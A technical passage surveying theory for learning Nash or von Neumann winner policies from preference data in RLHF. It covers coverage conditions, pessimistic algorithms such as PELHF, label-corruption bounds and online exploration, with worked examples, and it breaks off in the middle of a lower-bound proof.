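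This counterexample is not a preference game, because in a preference game a response must tie with its own copy. Games X and Y are preference games, but their dataset is unusual. If both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from one behavior policy, a dataset with many 1–1 and 2–2 pairs also has many 1–2 pairs. Single-policy coverage is also insufficient under that kind of sampling, but the proof needs a different construction, with responses that the behavior policy never produces.

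### Covering every deviation

Unilateral coverage, which Cui and Du call unilateral concentration, rules out these examples. Let (μ*, ν*) be an equilibrium. The dataset must cover (μ*, ν) for every policy ν of the second player, and (μ, ν*) for every policy μ of the first. A dataset covers a pair of policies if it gives positive probability to every combination of step, state and actions that the pair can produce. Checking deterministic deviations is enough, since a randomized deviation is a mixture of them.

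The matching coefficient measures how thin the coverage is at its worst point. Write d_h(s, a, b; μ, ν) for the probability that play under μ and ν is in state s at step h with actions a and b, and ρ_h(s, a, b) for the same probability in the data. Then

C* is the minimum, over equilibria (μ*, ν*), of the maximum, over μ, ν, h, s, a, and b, of the larger of d_h(s, a, b; μ*, ν)/ρ_h(s, a, b) and d_h(s, a, b; μ, ν*)/ρ_h(s, a, b).

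In a one-shot game, where the players act once and there is only one state, the quantity to maximize is the larger of μ*(a) and ν*(b), divided by ρ(a, b).

Unilateral coverage requires more data when the equilibrium randomizes over more actions. If each player has 100 actions and the equilibrium is a single pair, the data must cover one row and one column of the payoff table, or 199 of its 10,000 entries. If the equilibrium uses all 100 actions, the data must cover every entry. Preference cycles tend toward the second case. In the running example, the von Neumann winner uses A, B and C, so the data must include all three matchups. If each makes up a third of the data, the coefficient is (4/7)/(1/3), or about 1.7. This calculation counts a comparison of A with C as data on both orders of the pair, and leaves out ties, which need no data. In the earlier dataset, which has only three comparisons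 of A with C, the coefficient is about 380.

### Caution on behalf of both players

Cui and Du's algorithm, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, works backward from the last step, computing a low and a high estimate of the payoff for each state and pair of actions. Each estimate adds the observed reward to the estimated value of the next state, then subtracts a margin for the low estimate or adds one for the high estimate. In the simpler of their two versions, the margin is 4√(H²ι/N), where N is the number of times the data contain that state and action pair at that step (or 1 if they never do) and ι is a logarithmic factor. The algorithm then solves two small games in each state, one with the low payoffs and one with the high payoffs. The first player takes its policy from the equilibrium of the low game, and the second from the equilibrium of the high game. The high estimate is the cautious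 one for the second player because that player tries to minimize the payoff.

The proof extends the argument for scalar rewards, and it is easiest to follow in a one-shot game. Let V(μ, ν) be the true payoff, V* its value at equilibrium, and L(μ, ν) the low estimate. Let μ̂ be the policy that maximizes its worst case under L. Then

V* − min_ν V(μ̂, ν) ≤ V* − min_ν L(μ̂, ν) ≤ V* − min_ν L(μ*, ν) ≤ max_ν [V(μ*, ν) − L(μ*, ν)].

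The first two steps carry over from the scalar proof, except that each policy is now judged by its worst case. The third step holds because μ* achieves a value of at least V* against any opponent. The right side contains only errors on matchups where the first player plays μ*. The second player's bound follows the same way, with ν* fixed and the first player's policy allowed to vary.

In a preference game, the second player's high estimates are 1 minus the first player's low estimates with the roles swapped, so both calculations give the same policy. The learner therefore needs to find only one policy, but it must train it against a separate imagined opponent. Self-play with a single cautious reward has no such opponent, which is why it stayed at A in the running example.

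The same example shows what the algorithm does when coverage is poor. Suppose A won two of its three comparisons with C, and the other results match the true win rates. Taking the lower end of a 95% interval for each matchup gives these low estimates:

| Policy | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Always B | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Always C | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

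The policy with the highest guaranteed win rate, 0.33, plays A 59% of the time, B 41% of the time, and C never. Its true worst case is 0.34, against an opponent who always plays A, so the guarantee holds. Always playing A is better, though, because its true worst case is 0.40. Pessimism guarantees a good policy only when the equilibrium's matchups are well covered. If the dataset also had a thousand comparisons of A with C, with C winning 600, the same calculation would give a policy that plays A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.30, 0.13 and 0.57. This policy is close to the von Neumann winner and would win at least 49.7% of the time against any opponent.

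For a game with S states, A actions for the first player and B for the second, the refined version of the algorithm has a duality gap of order

√(C* S A B H³ / n),

ignoring logarithms, once the number of recorded games n is at least C*SABH⁴. The learner doesn't need to know C*. An ordinary MDP is a special case in which one player has no choice, so lower bounds for MDPs apply to games too, and the best known one is of order √(C*SH³/n). The only possible excess is the factor AB, and Cui and Du leave open whether anyone can remove it. They do remove it for games where the players take turns, because those always have an equilibrium without randomization.

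### What "necessary" means here

Cui and Du call unilateral coverage necessary and sufficient, but it is necessary only as a general assumption, not for learning from every dataset. Their impossibility theorem applies to the class of one-shot games and data distributions where the data miss at most one deterministic deviation and cover the rest with a ratio of at most 2A + 2B. For any algorithm, some game and distribution in this class leave a duality gap of at least 0.25, however much data the algorithm receives. So no assumption weaker than unilateral coverage is enough to guarantee success in every case that satisfies it. Cui and Du note in a footnote that other minimal assumptions could exist that are neither weaker nor stronger than this one.

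The theorem does not rule out learning individual games without unilateral coverage. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and in every recorded round the first player chose action 1 and got 1, while the second player tried both of its actions. Unilateral coverage fails because the data contain no deviation by the first player. But action 1 is optimal for the first player because it earns the maximum payoff against both of the second player's actions. Any policy is optimal for the second player, since none can push the payoff below 1 against action 1. The learner therefore has an exact equilibrium without knowing what the first player's action 2 would have earned.

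In work concurrent with Cui and Du's, Zhong and colleagues (2022) study games where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They also find that covering the equilibrium is not enough, and they give a pessimistic algorithm that works under a linear version of unilateral coverage.

### Ruling out bad deviations early

The last step of the one-shot proof is looser than necessary because it allows for the worst error over all opponents. The proof only has to account for the error for the opponent who looks strongest against μ* under the low estimates. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) use this kind of observation to prove a better guarantee in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*.

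Their algorithm keeps a version space of value functions that fit the data. For each candidate pair of policies, it estimates how much a player could gain by deviating, using the highest value in the version space for the deviation and the lowest for the candidate. It then picks the candidate with the smallest estimated gain. If the function class is rich enough, the largest gain available to any player at the chosen policy is at most

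max over players of min over deviations π̃ of [Δ(π̃) + Δ(π*) + subopt(π̃)].

Here π* is the equilibrium, and a deviation π̃ changes one player's part of it. The width Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of π̃ consistent with the data. The term subopt(π̃) is how far the highest plausible value of π̃ falls below the highest plausible value of any deviation. Unilateral coverage would require a small Δ for every deviation, but this bound needs only one deviation per player that the data cover well and that looks nearly as good as the best. A deviation with a wide interval does not weaken the bound if even the top of its interval is too low to give a player a reason to deviate.

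They illustrate the improvement with a game in which the first player gets these payoffs:

| First player's action | Second chooses 1 | Second chooses 2 | Second chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium is (1, 1). (The paper has the row player minimizing and the column player maximizing, but (1, 1) is an equilibrium only with those roles reversed.) The data contain the equilibrium pair with probability p₁ and each of the four single-player deviations with a much smaller probability p₂. A bound based on unilateral coverage needs about 1/(p₂ε²) samples for a gap of ε, because it asks for precision ε on every deviation. But each deviation costs the player who makes it 0.25, so a rough estimate is enough to dismiss it. After that, only the equilibrium's own payoff needs a precise estimate, and the total is about

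max{1/p₂, 1/(p₁ε²)}.

With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the requirement falls from about 10 million samples to about 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The saving depends on deviations being clearly bad, which limits its value for preference cycles. Every response that the von Neumann winner uses wins exactly half the time against it, so a learner can never dismiss any of those responses as an opponent, and in the running example they include all three. The relaxation is more promising for responses outside the equilibrium that lose by a wide margin. A language model can write a vast number of these, including gibberish, but a learner using a simple table of win rates can't exclude a text until it has appeared in the data, so 1/p₂ remains in the sample requirement.

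Coverage can be easier to satisfy when the function class generalizes between texts. Zhang, Bai and Jiang measure coverage by the largest ratio, over functions in the class, between the squared error under the target policy and the squared error on the data. This ratio never exceeds the ratio of probabilities and can be much smaller. If every preference model in the class that fits the data also gives gibberish a low rating, the data doesn't need to include every gibberish string. However, the theorem assumes that the class has this structure, and the algorithm has to compare all candidate policies, so the result shows how much data is enough but doesn't provide a practical training method.

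### When responses are long texts

In the appendix to REBEL, Gao and colleagues apply unilateral coverage to preference games in which both players respond to a prompt once. Let μ now be the data distribution over responses, and let π_MW be the von Neumann winner. They define

C_uni = max over π, x, y, y″ of [π_MW(y | x) π(y″ | x)] / [μ(y | x) μ(y″ | x)],

and compare it with the coefficient for covering every policy,

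C_all = max over π, x, y of π(y | x)/μ(y | x).

They state that C_all ≤ C_uni ≤ C_all². To see why, fix a prompt x. C_uni multiplies two ratios that can be maximized separately. The maximum of the first is K(x), the largest value of π_MW(y | x)/μ(y | x) over responses. The maximum of the second is M(x), the largest value of π(y″ | x)/μ(y″ | x) over all policies and responses, which is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response under μ. So C_uni is the maximum of K(x)M(x) over prompts, and C_all is the maximum of M(x).

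π_MW and μ each sum to 1, so their ratio is at least 1 for some response, and K(x) ≥ 1. At the prompt with the largest M(x), this gives C_uni ≥ C_all. The von Neumann winner is one of the policies in the definition of M(x), so K(x) ≤ M(x) and C_uni ≤ C_all². In the running example with uniform data, K is 12/7 and M is 3, so C_uni is 36/7, or about 5.1, which lies between C_all = 3 and C_all² = 9.

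Gao and colleagues call the two conditions equivalent, which is true in the sense that one coefficient is finite exactly when the other is. This holds because the formula assumes that the two responses in a comparison are drawn independently. Covering the equilibrium against every opponent then requires μ to produce every possible response, and therefore every possible pair. The data can satisfy the weaker condition of covering only one row and one column only if the collector can choose pairs jointly, for instance by comparing many responses with one fixed response.

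For long texts, this makes the coefficient enormous. The rarest of N responses has a probability of at most 1/N, so C_all is at least N, and therefore so is C_uni. For the 100-token texts in the earlier example, N is about 10⁴⁷⁰. Better data can't fix this, because M(x) is at least N even if the comparisons come from the von Neumann winner, so that K(x) = 1 and single-policy coverage is perfect. Ordinary texts can also have very large coverage ratios. If a model gives each token of an ordinary 100-token answer a probability of 1/2, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so an opponent that always writes that answer has a coverage ratio of about 10³⁰.

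Gao and colleagues prove that after T rounds, REBEL has a duality gap of order

√(1/T) + √(C_all · ε),

where ε is now the mean squared error of each round's regression. With the constants from their proof, keeping the second term below 0.1 in win probability would require ε of about 10⁻⁴⁷³ for the 100-token texts. They note that their condition is much stronger than single-policy coverage, conjecture that this is the price of general preferences, and leave the exact requirement to future work. A bound for language models that says anything useful has to limit which opponents count, or measure coverage through what the preference model can generalize, as Zhang, Bai and Jiang do.

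### Comparisons of whole games

Cui and Du's theorems assume that the dataset records rewards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues study what changes if it records only preferences. In their setting, several agents play a game together, and for each agent a label records which of two complete plays was better for that agent. In a preference game, by contrast, a person compares one player's response with the other's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume that each agent has a scalar reward and that its labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so their results don't cover cyclic labels.

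Zhang, Wang and colleagues again find that covering the equilibrium alone is not enough, since it can leave a gap of 0.5, as games X and Y show. (Comparing the two ties reveals only that they have equal payoffs, but even knowing both payoffs would not help the learner.) Unilateral coverage is enough when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The algorithm fits each agent's reward by maximum likelihood and builds a confidence region around it. It then chooses the joint policy with the smallest pessimistic gap, which is an optimistic value for each agent's best deviation minus a pessimistic value for its current policy. Rewards are learned from the difference between the features of the two compared plays, so a large set of nearly identical plays carries little information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that this algorithm is not computationally efficient.

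Their experiments therefore use a simpler method that fits a reward model, penalizes actions that are rare in the data, and trains the agents with a standard multi-agent algorithm. The labels are simulated from the true returns. The four datasets mix plays by expert agents, plays in which one partially trained "rookie" joins a team of experts, plays by all-rookie teams, and random plays. Each dataset has 38,400 plays in the simpler environments and 960 in Overcooked, where two agents move objects around a grid. The table gives the resulting returns, where higher is better.

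| Dataset | Expert : one rookie : all rookies : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.16 | −18.89 | 238.89 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.03 | −18.80 | 221.80 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −20.98 | −18.80 | 35.26 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.01 | −28.97 | 3.36 |

Comparing Mix-Unilateral with Mix-Expert bears most directly on the theory, since they differ only in whether a quarter of the plays have one rookie or all experts. In Overcooked, the plays with one rookie raise the return from about 35 to 222, although both figures vary a lot between runs. In Reference, where each agent knows only the other's target, the plays with one rookie make no difference, and making a quarter of the plays random is enough to avoid the failure seen with pure expert data. In Spread, where agents try to cover landmarks without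 colliding, all four datasets do about equally well. In a fourth environment, a game of tag, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that expert data mattered more than diversity.

The Overcooked result also depends on the training algorithm. With one alternative algorithm, Mix-Unilateral again scores far higher than Mix-Expert (215 to 50). With another, both score 0, and even the diversified dataset reaches only about 17.

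These results support collecting varied data more clearly than they support unilateral coverage. The experiments measure the return of agents on the same team, not distance from equilibrium, and a few rookies represent only a small share of possible deviations. Poor reward learning could also explain the failures. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the reward model for Reference only on expert plays, its predictions collapsed and carried no useful signal, probably because the plays were too similar to compare.

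Pessimism was still necessary with varied data. With the diversified dataset in Overcooked, the agents scored 0 without the penalty for rare actions, about 150 with a moderate penalty, and about 239 with a penalty ten times as strong.

### Wrong labels

The coefficient C* also limits the error caused by corrupted labels. To see this in a one-shot preference game, suppose someone can flip a fraction κ of all the labels. If a pair makes up a share s of the data, flipping only its labels can move its observed win rate by as much as κ/s, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce this error. Now fix the opponent's response y′. The error in the equilibrium's win rate is at most the sum, over responses y, of μ*(y) times the fraction of all labels that are flipped on the pair (y, y′), divided by that pair's share. By definition, μ*(y) divided by the share is at most C*, so the total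 error is at most C*κ.

A pessimistic learner can allow for this by including in its version space every preference function that fits the data after some set of flips of that size. The one-shot proof still works, with an extra term of at most 2C*κ. With 1% of the labels wrong, this term is about 0.03 if C* is 1.7, but 7.6 if C* is 380, which makes the bound useless.

Positive coverage alone therefore offers little protection against flipped labels. Suppose 1% of the data compares two different responses and the rest is ties between identical copies. If the first response wins 75% of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels on that pair, or 0.25% of the dataset, makes the matchup look even. The same is true if the second response wins 75% of the time. The learner can't tell these two games apart, so whatever policy it picks, an opponent can win at least 62.5% of the time in one of them.

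## Pessimistic equilibrium learning from human feedback (PELHF)

Cui and Du's table of payoff estimates can't hold every response a language model might write, so Ye and colleagues work with a class of preference models instead and add the KL penalty toward the reference policy. Their algorithm, pessimistic equilibrium learning from human feedback (PELHF), came with the first offline guarantee for the regularized preference game. It returns one policy π̂, and the guarantee bounds that policy's shortfall,

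J(π⋆, π⋆) − min over π′ of J(π̂, π′),

which is half the duality gap when both players use π̂.

### The algorithm

Let 𝒫 be a finite class of candidate preference functions that contains the true function P, and let Q be any member of 𝒫. PELHF has three steps.

1. Fit P̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form the version space, which contains every Q in 𝒫 that satisfies Σᵢ [Q(yᵢ ≻ yᵢ′ | xᵢ) − P̂(yᵢ ≻ yᵢ′ | xᵢ)]² ≤ β²/2, where β² = 2 log(|𝒫|/δ) and δ is the allowed probability of failure.
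3. Return the policy π with the highest value of min over π′, and over Q in the version space, of J_Q(π, π′). Here J_Q is the regularized payoff with Q in place of P.

The second step compares functions only on pairs that appear in the dataset, so a function can differ from P̂ by any amount on pairs nobody compared. In the earlier dataset, A won two of its three comparisons with C. Suppose Λ = log(|𝒫|/δ) is 20. At δ = 0.05 this allows about 24 million candidate functions, enough for each of the three win rates to take about 290 values. With a thousand comparisons of A with B, lowering A's win rate against B from 0.9 to 0.6 adds 1,000 × 0.3² = 90 to the sum, which is far over the limit. Lowering A's win rate against C from 0.67 to 0 adds only 1.3. The version space therefore includes functions in which A always loses to C and others in which A always wins.

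The third step evaluates each candidate policy against its worst opponent and worst preference function together. The worst function must be a single member of the class, so one limit covers its errors on all prompts and pairs together. This is less pessimistic than taking the lowest plausible value for each pair separately.

Pessimism works only if the version space contains the true P. The reason it does is that a wrong function rarely fits the labels better than the true one. If Q's squared differences from P, summed over the dataset, come to s, then Q has a higher likelihood than P with probability at most e^(−s/2). For s > 2Λ this is below δ/|𝒫|, and there are at most |𝒫| such functions, so with probability at least 1 − δ none of them becomes P̂. (The lemma in the paper has Λ where this argument gives 2Λ, and the limit in step 2 follows the lemma. The limit should be twice as large.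 The final bound keeps its constant, up to a factor of two in δ, because the proof has slack elsewhere.)

### The guarantee

Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π⋆, π⋆) − min over π′ of J(π̂, π′) ≤ 4β√(C/n),

where n is the number of comparisons and C is the coverage coefficient:

C = max over π′ and Q of (E[Q(π⋆ ≻ π′ | x) − P̂(π⋆ ≻ π′ | x)])² / E_data[(Q(y ≻ y′ | x) − P̂(y ≻ y′ | x))²].

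The numerator is the squared average disagreement between Q and P̂ about a match between π⋆ and some opponent. The denominator is their average squared disagreement on pairs like those in the dataset. If C is small, two functions that agree on the data must nearly agree about every match that π⋆ plays. This is unilateral coverage again, but measured through the preference models, as in Zhang, Bai and Jiang's work on Markov games.

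In the running example with a negligible KL penalty, the coverage coefficient C is about 1.2 if the three matchups are equally common in the data. In the dataset with only three comparisons of A with C, the coefficient is about 218, nearly all of it due to an opponent that always plays A. Collecting more data in the same proportions would eventually help, because it would add comparisons of A with C, but it would take about 180 times as many comparisons in total to reach the same guarantee as with balanced data.

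The constants make the bound demanding even when coverage is good. With Λ = 20, C = 10 and n = 10,000, it is

4 × √40 × √(10/10,000) ≈ 0.80.

This bound is not useful, because the untrained reference policy already has a shortfall of at most 0.5. That policy incurs no KL penalty, and its win rate can't fall below 0. The bound drops to 0.5 at 25,600 comparisons and to 0.05 at about 2.56 million. Λ = 20 is also a low value. If every setting of a billion 16-bit weights counted as a separate function, Λ would be about 11 billion. Finer measures of class size can give smaller figures, but the formula is better for showing what the error depends on than for predicting how much data a developer needs.

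The strength of the KL penalty affects the bound only through π⋆. Later analyses use the penalty to improve the rate from 1/√n to 1/n.

### Why only one error matters

Zhang and colleagues restate the proof in *Beyond Pessimism* as a sum of five terms. Write L(π, π′) for the pessimistic payoff, the lowest J_Q(π, π′) over the version space. Three opponents come into the proof:

- o⋆ is the strongest opponent of π⋆ according to L.
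- ô is the strongest opponent of π̂ according to L.
- o† is the strongest opponent of π̂ according to the true payoff J.

The shortfall is J(π⋆, π⋆) − J(π̂, o†). Adding and subtracting intermediate payoffs splits it as follows.

| Term | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| J(π⋆, π⋆) − J(π⋆, o⋆) | at most 0 | At equilibrium, no opponent does better against π⋆ than π⋆ itself |
| J(π⋆, o⋆) − L(π⋆, o⋆) | can be positive | Estimation error on a match that π⋆ plays |
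| L(π⋆, o⋆) − L(π̂, ô) | at most 0 | π̂ has the highest worst case under L |
| L(π̂, ô) − L(π̂, o†) | at most 0 | ô is the strongest opponent of π̂ under L |
| L(π̂, o†) − J(π̂, o†) | at most 0 | L never exceeds J when the version space contains P |

Pessimism determines the sign of the last row. If the learner solved the game under P̂ instead, the third and fourth rows would still be at most zero, because this only requires π̂ to be optimal for the payoff the learner uses. But the last row would become the error of P̂ on a match between the learned policy and its true strongest opponent. That error can be large and positive if training has exploited P̂'s mistakes.

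The remaining error is in the second row. Both payoffs there involve the same two policies, so the KL penalties cancel and leave a difference in win rates. With Q_low as the function that gives the lowest payoff, the difference is

[P(π⋆ ≻ o⋆) − P̂(π⋆ ≻ o⋆)] + [P̂(π⋆ ≻ o⋆) − Q_low(π⋆ ≻ o⋆)].

P and Q_low both belong to the version space, so each is close to P̂ on the recorded pairs. A standard concentration inequality extends this to new pairs from the same source, where the corrected limit of 2Λ gives an average squared difference from P̂ of at most 8Λ/n. By the definition of C, each bracket is then at most √(8CΛ/n), and the two together are at most 4√(2Λ)·√(C/n), the bound in the theorem. A learner that used P̂ directly would have only the first bracket here, so pessimism roughly doubles this error but removes the error in the last row.

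### Subtracting an uncertainty bonus

An appendix to the paper gives a second version of PELHF, which lowers the estimated win rates directly. It replaces P̂(y ≻ y′ | x) with

P̂(y ≻ y′ | x) − β Γ(x, y, y′),

and solves the regularized game with these lower payoffs. The bonus Γ is the largest value, over functions Q in the class, of

|Q(y ≻ y′ | x) − P̂(y ≻ y′ | x)| / √(λ + Σᵢ [Q(yᵢ ≻ yᵢ′ | xᵢ) − P̂(yᵢ ≻ yᵢ′ | xᵢ)]²),

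with λ = Λ. It is large when some function agrees with P̂ throughout the dataset but not on this pair. Although theorists usually call Γ a bonus, here it is a penalty for the learner.

The guarantee has the form

shortfall ≤ 4β√(C̃/n) − η⁻¹ E[KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂)].

Because of the subtracted KL term, the bound covers the policy as well as its payoff. The shortfall can't be negative, so the average KL divergence from π⋆ to π̂ is at most 4ηβ√(C̃/n), and π̂ approaches the equilibrium as n grows.

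The disadvantage is that C̃ can be much larger than C, because the bonus uses the worst function for each prompt separately. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely prompts, only one matchup matters for each, and the data always contain that matchup. Suppose also that the function class allows the win rate on each prompt to vary freely. Then C is 1, but C̃ is 1,000, because a function that is wrong on a single prompt has only a thousandth of the total error of one that is equally wrong on every prompt.

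Ye and colleagues prefer the version space in theory because it doesn't need an uncertainty estimate for each pair. They think a bonus may be easier to approximate in practice, and cite work that uses ensembles of reward models. Disagreement within an ensemble can approximate Γ, but models with the same architecture and training data can agree on a wrong answer. The reduction may then be smaller than the true error, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

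### Does coverage explode for language models?

Ye and colleagues don't expect C to be small for language models, and they give two measurements. In an RLHF run that Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022, the trained policy's responses were, on average, more than exp(25) (about 70 billion) times as likely under that policy as under the starting model. If C were as large as exp(25), reaching a shortfall of 0.05 would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ comparisons at Λ = 20. In their own case study, Ye and colleagues used 15,000 prompts, with Gemma-7B-it as the behavior policy and Gemma-2B-it as the model to align. The average KL divergence between the two was 456.4, which corresponds to a typical probability ratio of about 10¹⁹⁸.

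These measurements are of models from 2022 and early 2024, though long responses can produce enormous ratios in newer models too. Neither measures C itself. A large probability ratio allows C to be large but doesn't guarantee it, because a preference model may generalize from one model's answers to another's. Measuring C would require specifying a class of preference models and estimating how much models that agree on the data can disagree elsewhere.

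The KL penalty also limits the problem more than Theorem 1 suggests. The coefficient C accounts for every opponent, but the proof needs coverage only against o⋆. Ye and colleagues refine the theorem by replacing the maximum over opponents with a minimum. For any opponent, the shortfall is at most the error on its match with π⋆ plus the amount by which it is weaker than o⋆ under the pessimistic payoff. This resembles Zhang, Bai and Jiang's result, where the data can leave out clearly bad deviations.

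One can choose o⋆ itself, which is the best response to π⋆ under some preference function, so the e^η limit on probability ratios applies to it as well as to π⋆. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this limit. If the reference policy also generated both responses in every comparison, matching π⋆ against o⋆ can amplify the squared error by at most e^(2η), which can replace C in the theorem.

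At η = 1, the factor is 7.4, and with Λ = 20, reducing the shortfall to 0.05 takes about 1.9 million comparisons. At η = 10, the factor is about 490 million, and the number of comparisons rises to about 10¹⁴. So a developer can get coverage from a strong penalty, but the policy must then stay close to the reference policy. The two measurements fall outside this protection for different reasons. Gemma-7B-it is not the reference policy for Gemma-2B-it, so the limit doesn't apply to the distance between them. A ratio of exp(25) is possible in a game with win-rate payoffs only when η is at least 25, but ordinary RLHF can reach it under a stronger penalty because its reward scores aren't confined to the range from 0 to 1.

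### Steps without an efficient implementation

Even with good coverage, nobody has an efficient way to run PELHF exactly on a language model. For a fixed preference function, the worst opponent has the softmax form, so a learner could in principle check every function in the version space to find the worst combination of preference function and opponent for each candidate policy. This is slow with 24 million functions, and a neural network's functions can't be checked one by one. The learner would instead have to search over the network's weights for the model that makes the current policy look worst while still fitting the data, and repeat the search each time the policy changed. Computing Γ involves a similar search for every pair of responses.

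Finding an equilibrium is difficult even without the version space. Ye and colleagues assume a "Nash equilibrium oracle," a procedure that returns the exact regularized Nash policy for any preference function. For language models, only approximations exist, because the softmax formula has to be normalized over every possible text. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, call the reliance on such oracles a main drawback of Ye and colleagues' approach. Zhang and colleagues add that pessimistic methods require careful tuning. β is hard to set because it depends on the size of the model class, which has no natural value for a neural network. If β is too small, the version space may exclude the true preference function, and if it is too large, the learner is so pessimistic that it learns almost nothing from the data.

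### Collecting new comparisons

Ye and colleagues conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough to learn the optimal policy, and turn to an online setting in which the learner can request more labels. Their online algorithm works in T rounds with two policies. The main agent is the regularized Nash policy of the current fit P̂_t, with no pessimism or optimism. A second policy, the enhancer, exists only to find the main agent's blind spots. It is the opponent π′ that maximizes

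|Q(π_t ≻ π′) − P̂_t(π_t ≻ π′)| / √(λ + past squared disagreement between Q and P̂_t),

where π_t is the main agent and the worst Q in the class counts. The past disagreement is a sum over rounds, averaged over the comparisons in each round. The learner then samples m pairs, with one response from each policy, and people label them.

To see why this works, consider the main agent's true strongest opponent. The main agent's shortfall is at most a multiple of the uncertainty about its match with that opponent, and the enhancer's match is at least as uncertain. So if even the enhancer's match has little uncertainty, the main agent must be close to equilibrium. The uncertainty can't stay high forever, because every uncertain match adds data that rules functions out. The eluder coefficient d limits the sum of the squared uncertainties over all rounds, with each capped at 1. After T ≥ 2d rounds,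 at least one round has a squared uncertainty of 1/2 or less, and a large enough m turns this into a shortfall of at most ε. Theorem 2 sets

m = 18 T log(2T|𝒫|/δ) / ε².

With d = 10, Λ = 20 and ε = 0.05, this comes to 20 rounds of about 3.4 million comparisons, or 68 million in total. The offline bound needed only 2.56 million at C = 10, so the online guarantee requires more comparisons when the dataset already has good coverage. But d depends on the preference class and not on how the dataset was collected, so it is the same whether C is 10 or exp(25). The theorem guarantees that at least one of the T main agents is good but doesn't identify which, so the algorithm uses a validation set to choose one.

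The enhancer can be a strange policy because its objective rewards uncertainty rather than good responses. A modified version restricts it to policies whose KL divergence from the main agent is small relative to the uncertainty. With high probability, this set still includes the main agent's true strongest opponent. Under an extra assumption that limits probability ratios, the enhancer then also approaches equilibrium, but at a slower rate.

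A result by Nan and colleagues supports exploring deliberately. They study INPO, which samples only from its own changing policy, and construct a game in which it fails to discover important responses. With probability at least 1 − δ, its duality gap stays above a constant while the number of samples is below roughly (δ/4)e^(η/4). This threshold is about 900 million samples at η = 100 and δ = 0.05, but less than one sample at η = 10 with the same δ. The result therefore shows that self-play can fail when the penalty is weak, not that it fails in general. Ye and colleagues' method avoids the exponential dependence but needs the oracles, which INPO does not.

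### What the experiments tested

The experiments used an approximate version of the online algorithm, in which Ye and colleagues approximated the Nash policy with self-play IPO. IPO (identity preference optimization) is a method related to DPO that trains the policy toward a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, measured in log-probability relative to the reference policy. In the self-play form, the policy generates both responses and the fitted preference model chooses the preferred one. The minimizer of this loss is, in theory, the regularized Nash policy. However, training on whole-response log-probabilities usually failed to converge, so they averaged the log-probabilities over tokens. This changes the objective, so the theoretical equivalence no longer applies exactly.

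The implemented enhancer samples four responses from the main agent and keeps the winner of a small tournament. This keeps it close to the main agent. When the comparisons follow a scalar reward, the KL divergence between the two is at most log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. But the tournament picks the response that looks best, while the theoretical enhancer picks the opponent whose results are most uncertain. These choices can coincide, but the procedure doesn't measure uncertainty.

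Training started from Zephyr-SFT-7B and used 60,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. A preference model based on LLaMA3-8B, trained on about 700,000 comparisons, simulated human judges. In each of three rounds, the online method refitted its own preference model to all the comparisons so far and trained again from the starting model. The offline baselines, DPO and IPO, learned from two sampled responses per prompt. In the table, the middle column is the win rate against the offline IPO model according to the simulated judge. The last column is a percentage from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a GPT-4 model.

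| Model | Win rate against offline IPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.121 | 4.63 |
| Offline DPO | 0.41 | 9.33 |
| Offline IPO | 0.50 | 9.36 |
| Online, three rounds | 0.78 | 17.67 |

The gain is large, and the AlpacaEval result shows that it isn't confined to the judge that supplied the training labels. Its source is less clear. The online method received new labels on its own improved responses, but the paper doesn't compare it with online DPO using the same number of labels, or with a version that omits the tournament. Much of the improvement could therefore come from fresh data rather than from the game or exploration. The paper reports no error bars, citing the cost of training, and doesn't measure the duality gap or check whether the judge's preferences contain cycles.

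A smaller experiment trained offline IPO with KL penalties of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 (η = 10, 2 and 1). The model trained with the weakest penalty beat the starting model 88% of the time, compared with 80% and 71% for the stronger penalties. Overoptimization against errors in the data should hurt the model with the weakest penalty most, so these runs probably stopped short of the range where it sets in. Ye and colleagues trained no model with a version space or an uncertainty bonus, so their experiments don't test pessimism.

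## Iterative χPO and the impossibility of single-policy guarantees

PELHF needs data on π⋆ against its opponents. Games X and Y showed that data on the equilibrium alone isn't enough, but in their dataset both players always chose the same action. Huang and colleagues prove that the problem remains when the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from one policy. They also give an algorithm, iterative χPO, that can succeed with less than unilateral coverage. It uses a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy instead of a version space.

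### Two games that no dataset can tell apart

The theorem uses the rescaled preference function ℓ(y, y′) = 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1, which is 1 for a certain win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a certain loss. A duality gap measured in ℓ is therefore twice the gap in win probability. Theorem 7.1 states that there are two games, differing only in their preference functions, and a policy π_ref that generates the data, such that:

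- in each game, some von Neumann winner makes every response at most twice as likely as π_ref does;
- for every algorithm and every number of comparisons n, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the two games.

The problem remains hard even if the learner knows that the true preference function is one of these two, so the difficulty does not come from the size of the function class.

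The proof uses one prompt and four responses, a, b, c and d. Responses a, b and c tie with each other, and the games differ only in how these three perform against d.

| | a against d | b against d | c against d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | ties | always loses | always wins |
| Game 2 | always loses | ties | always loses |

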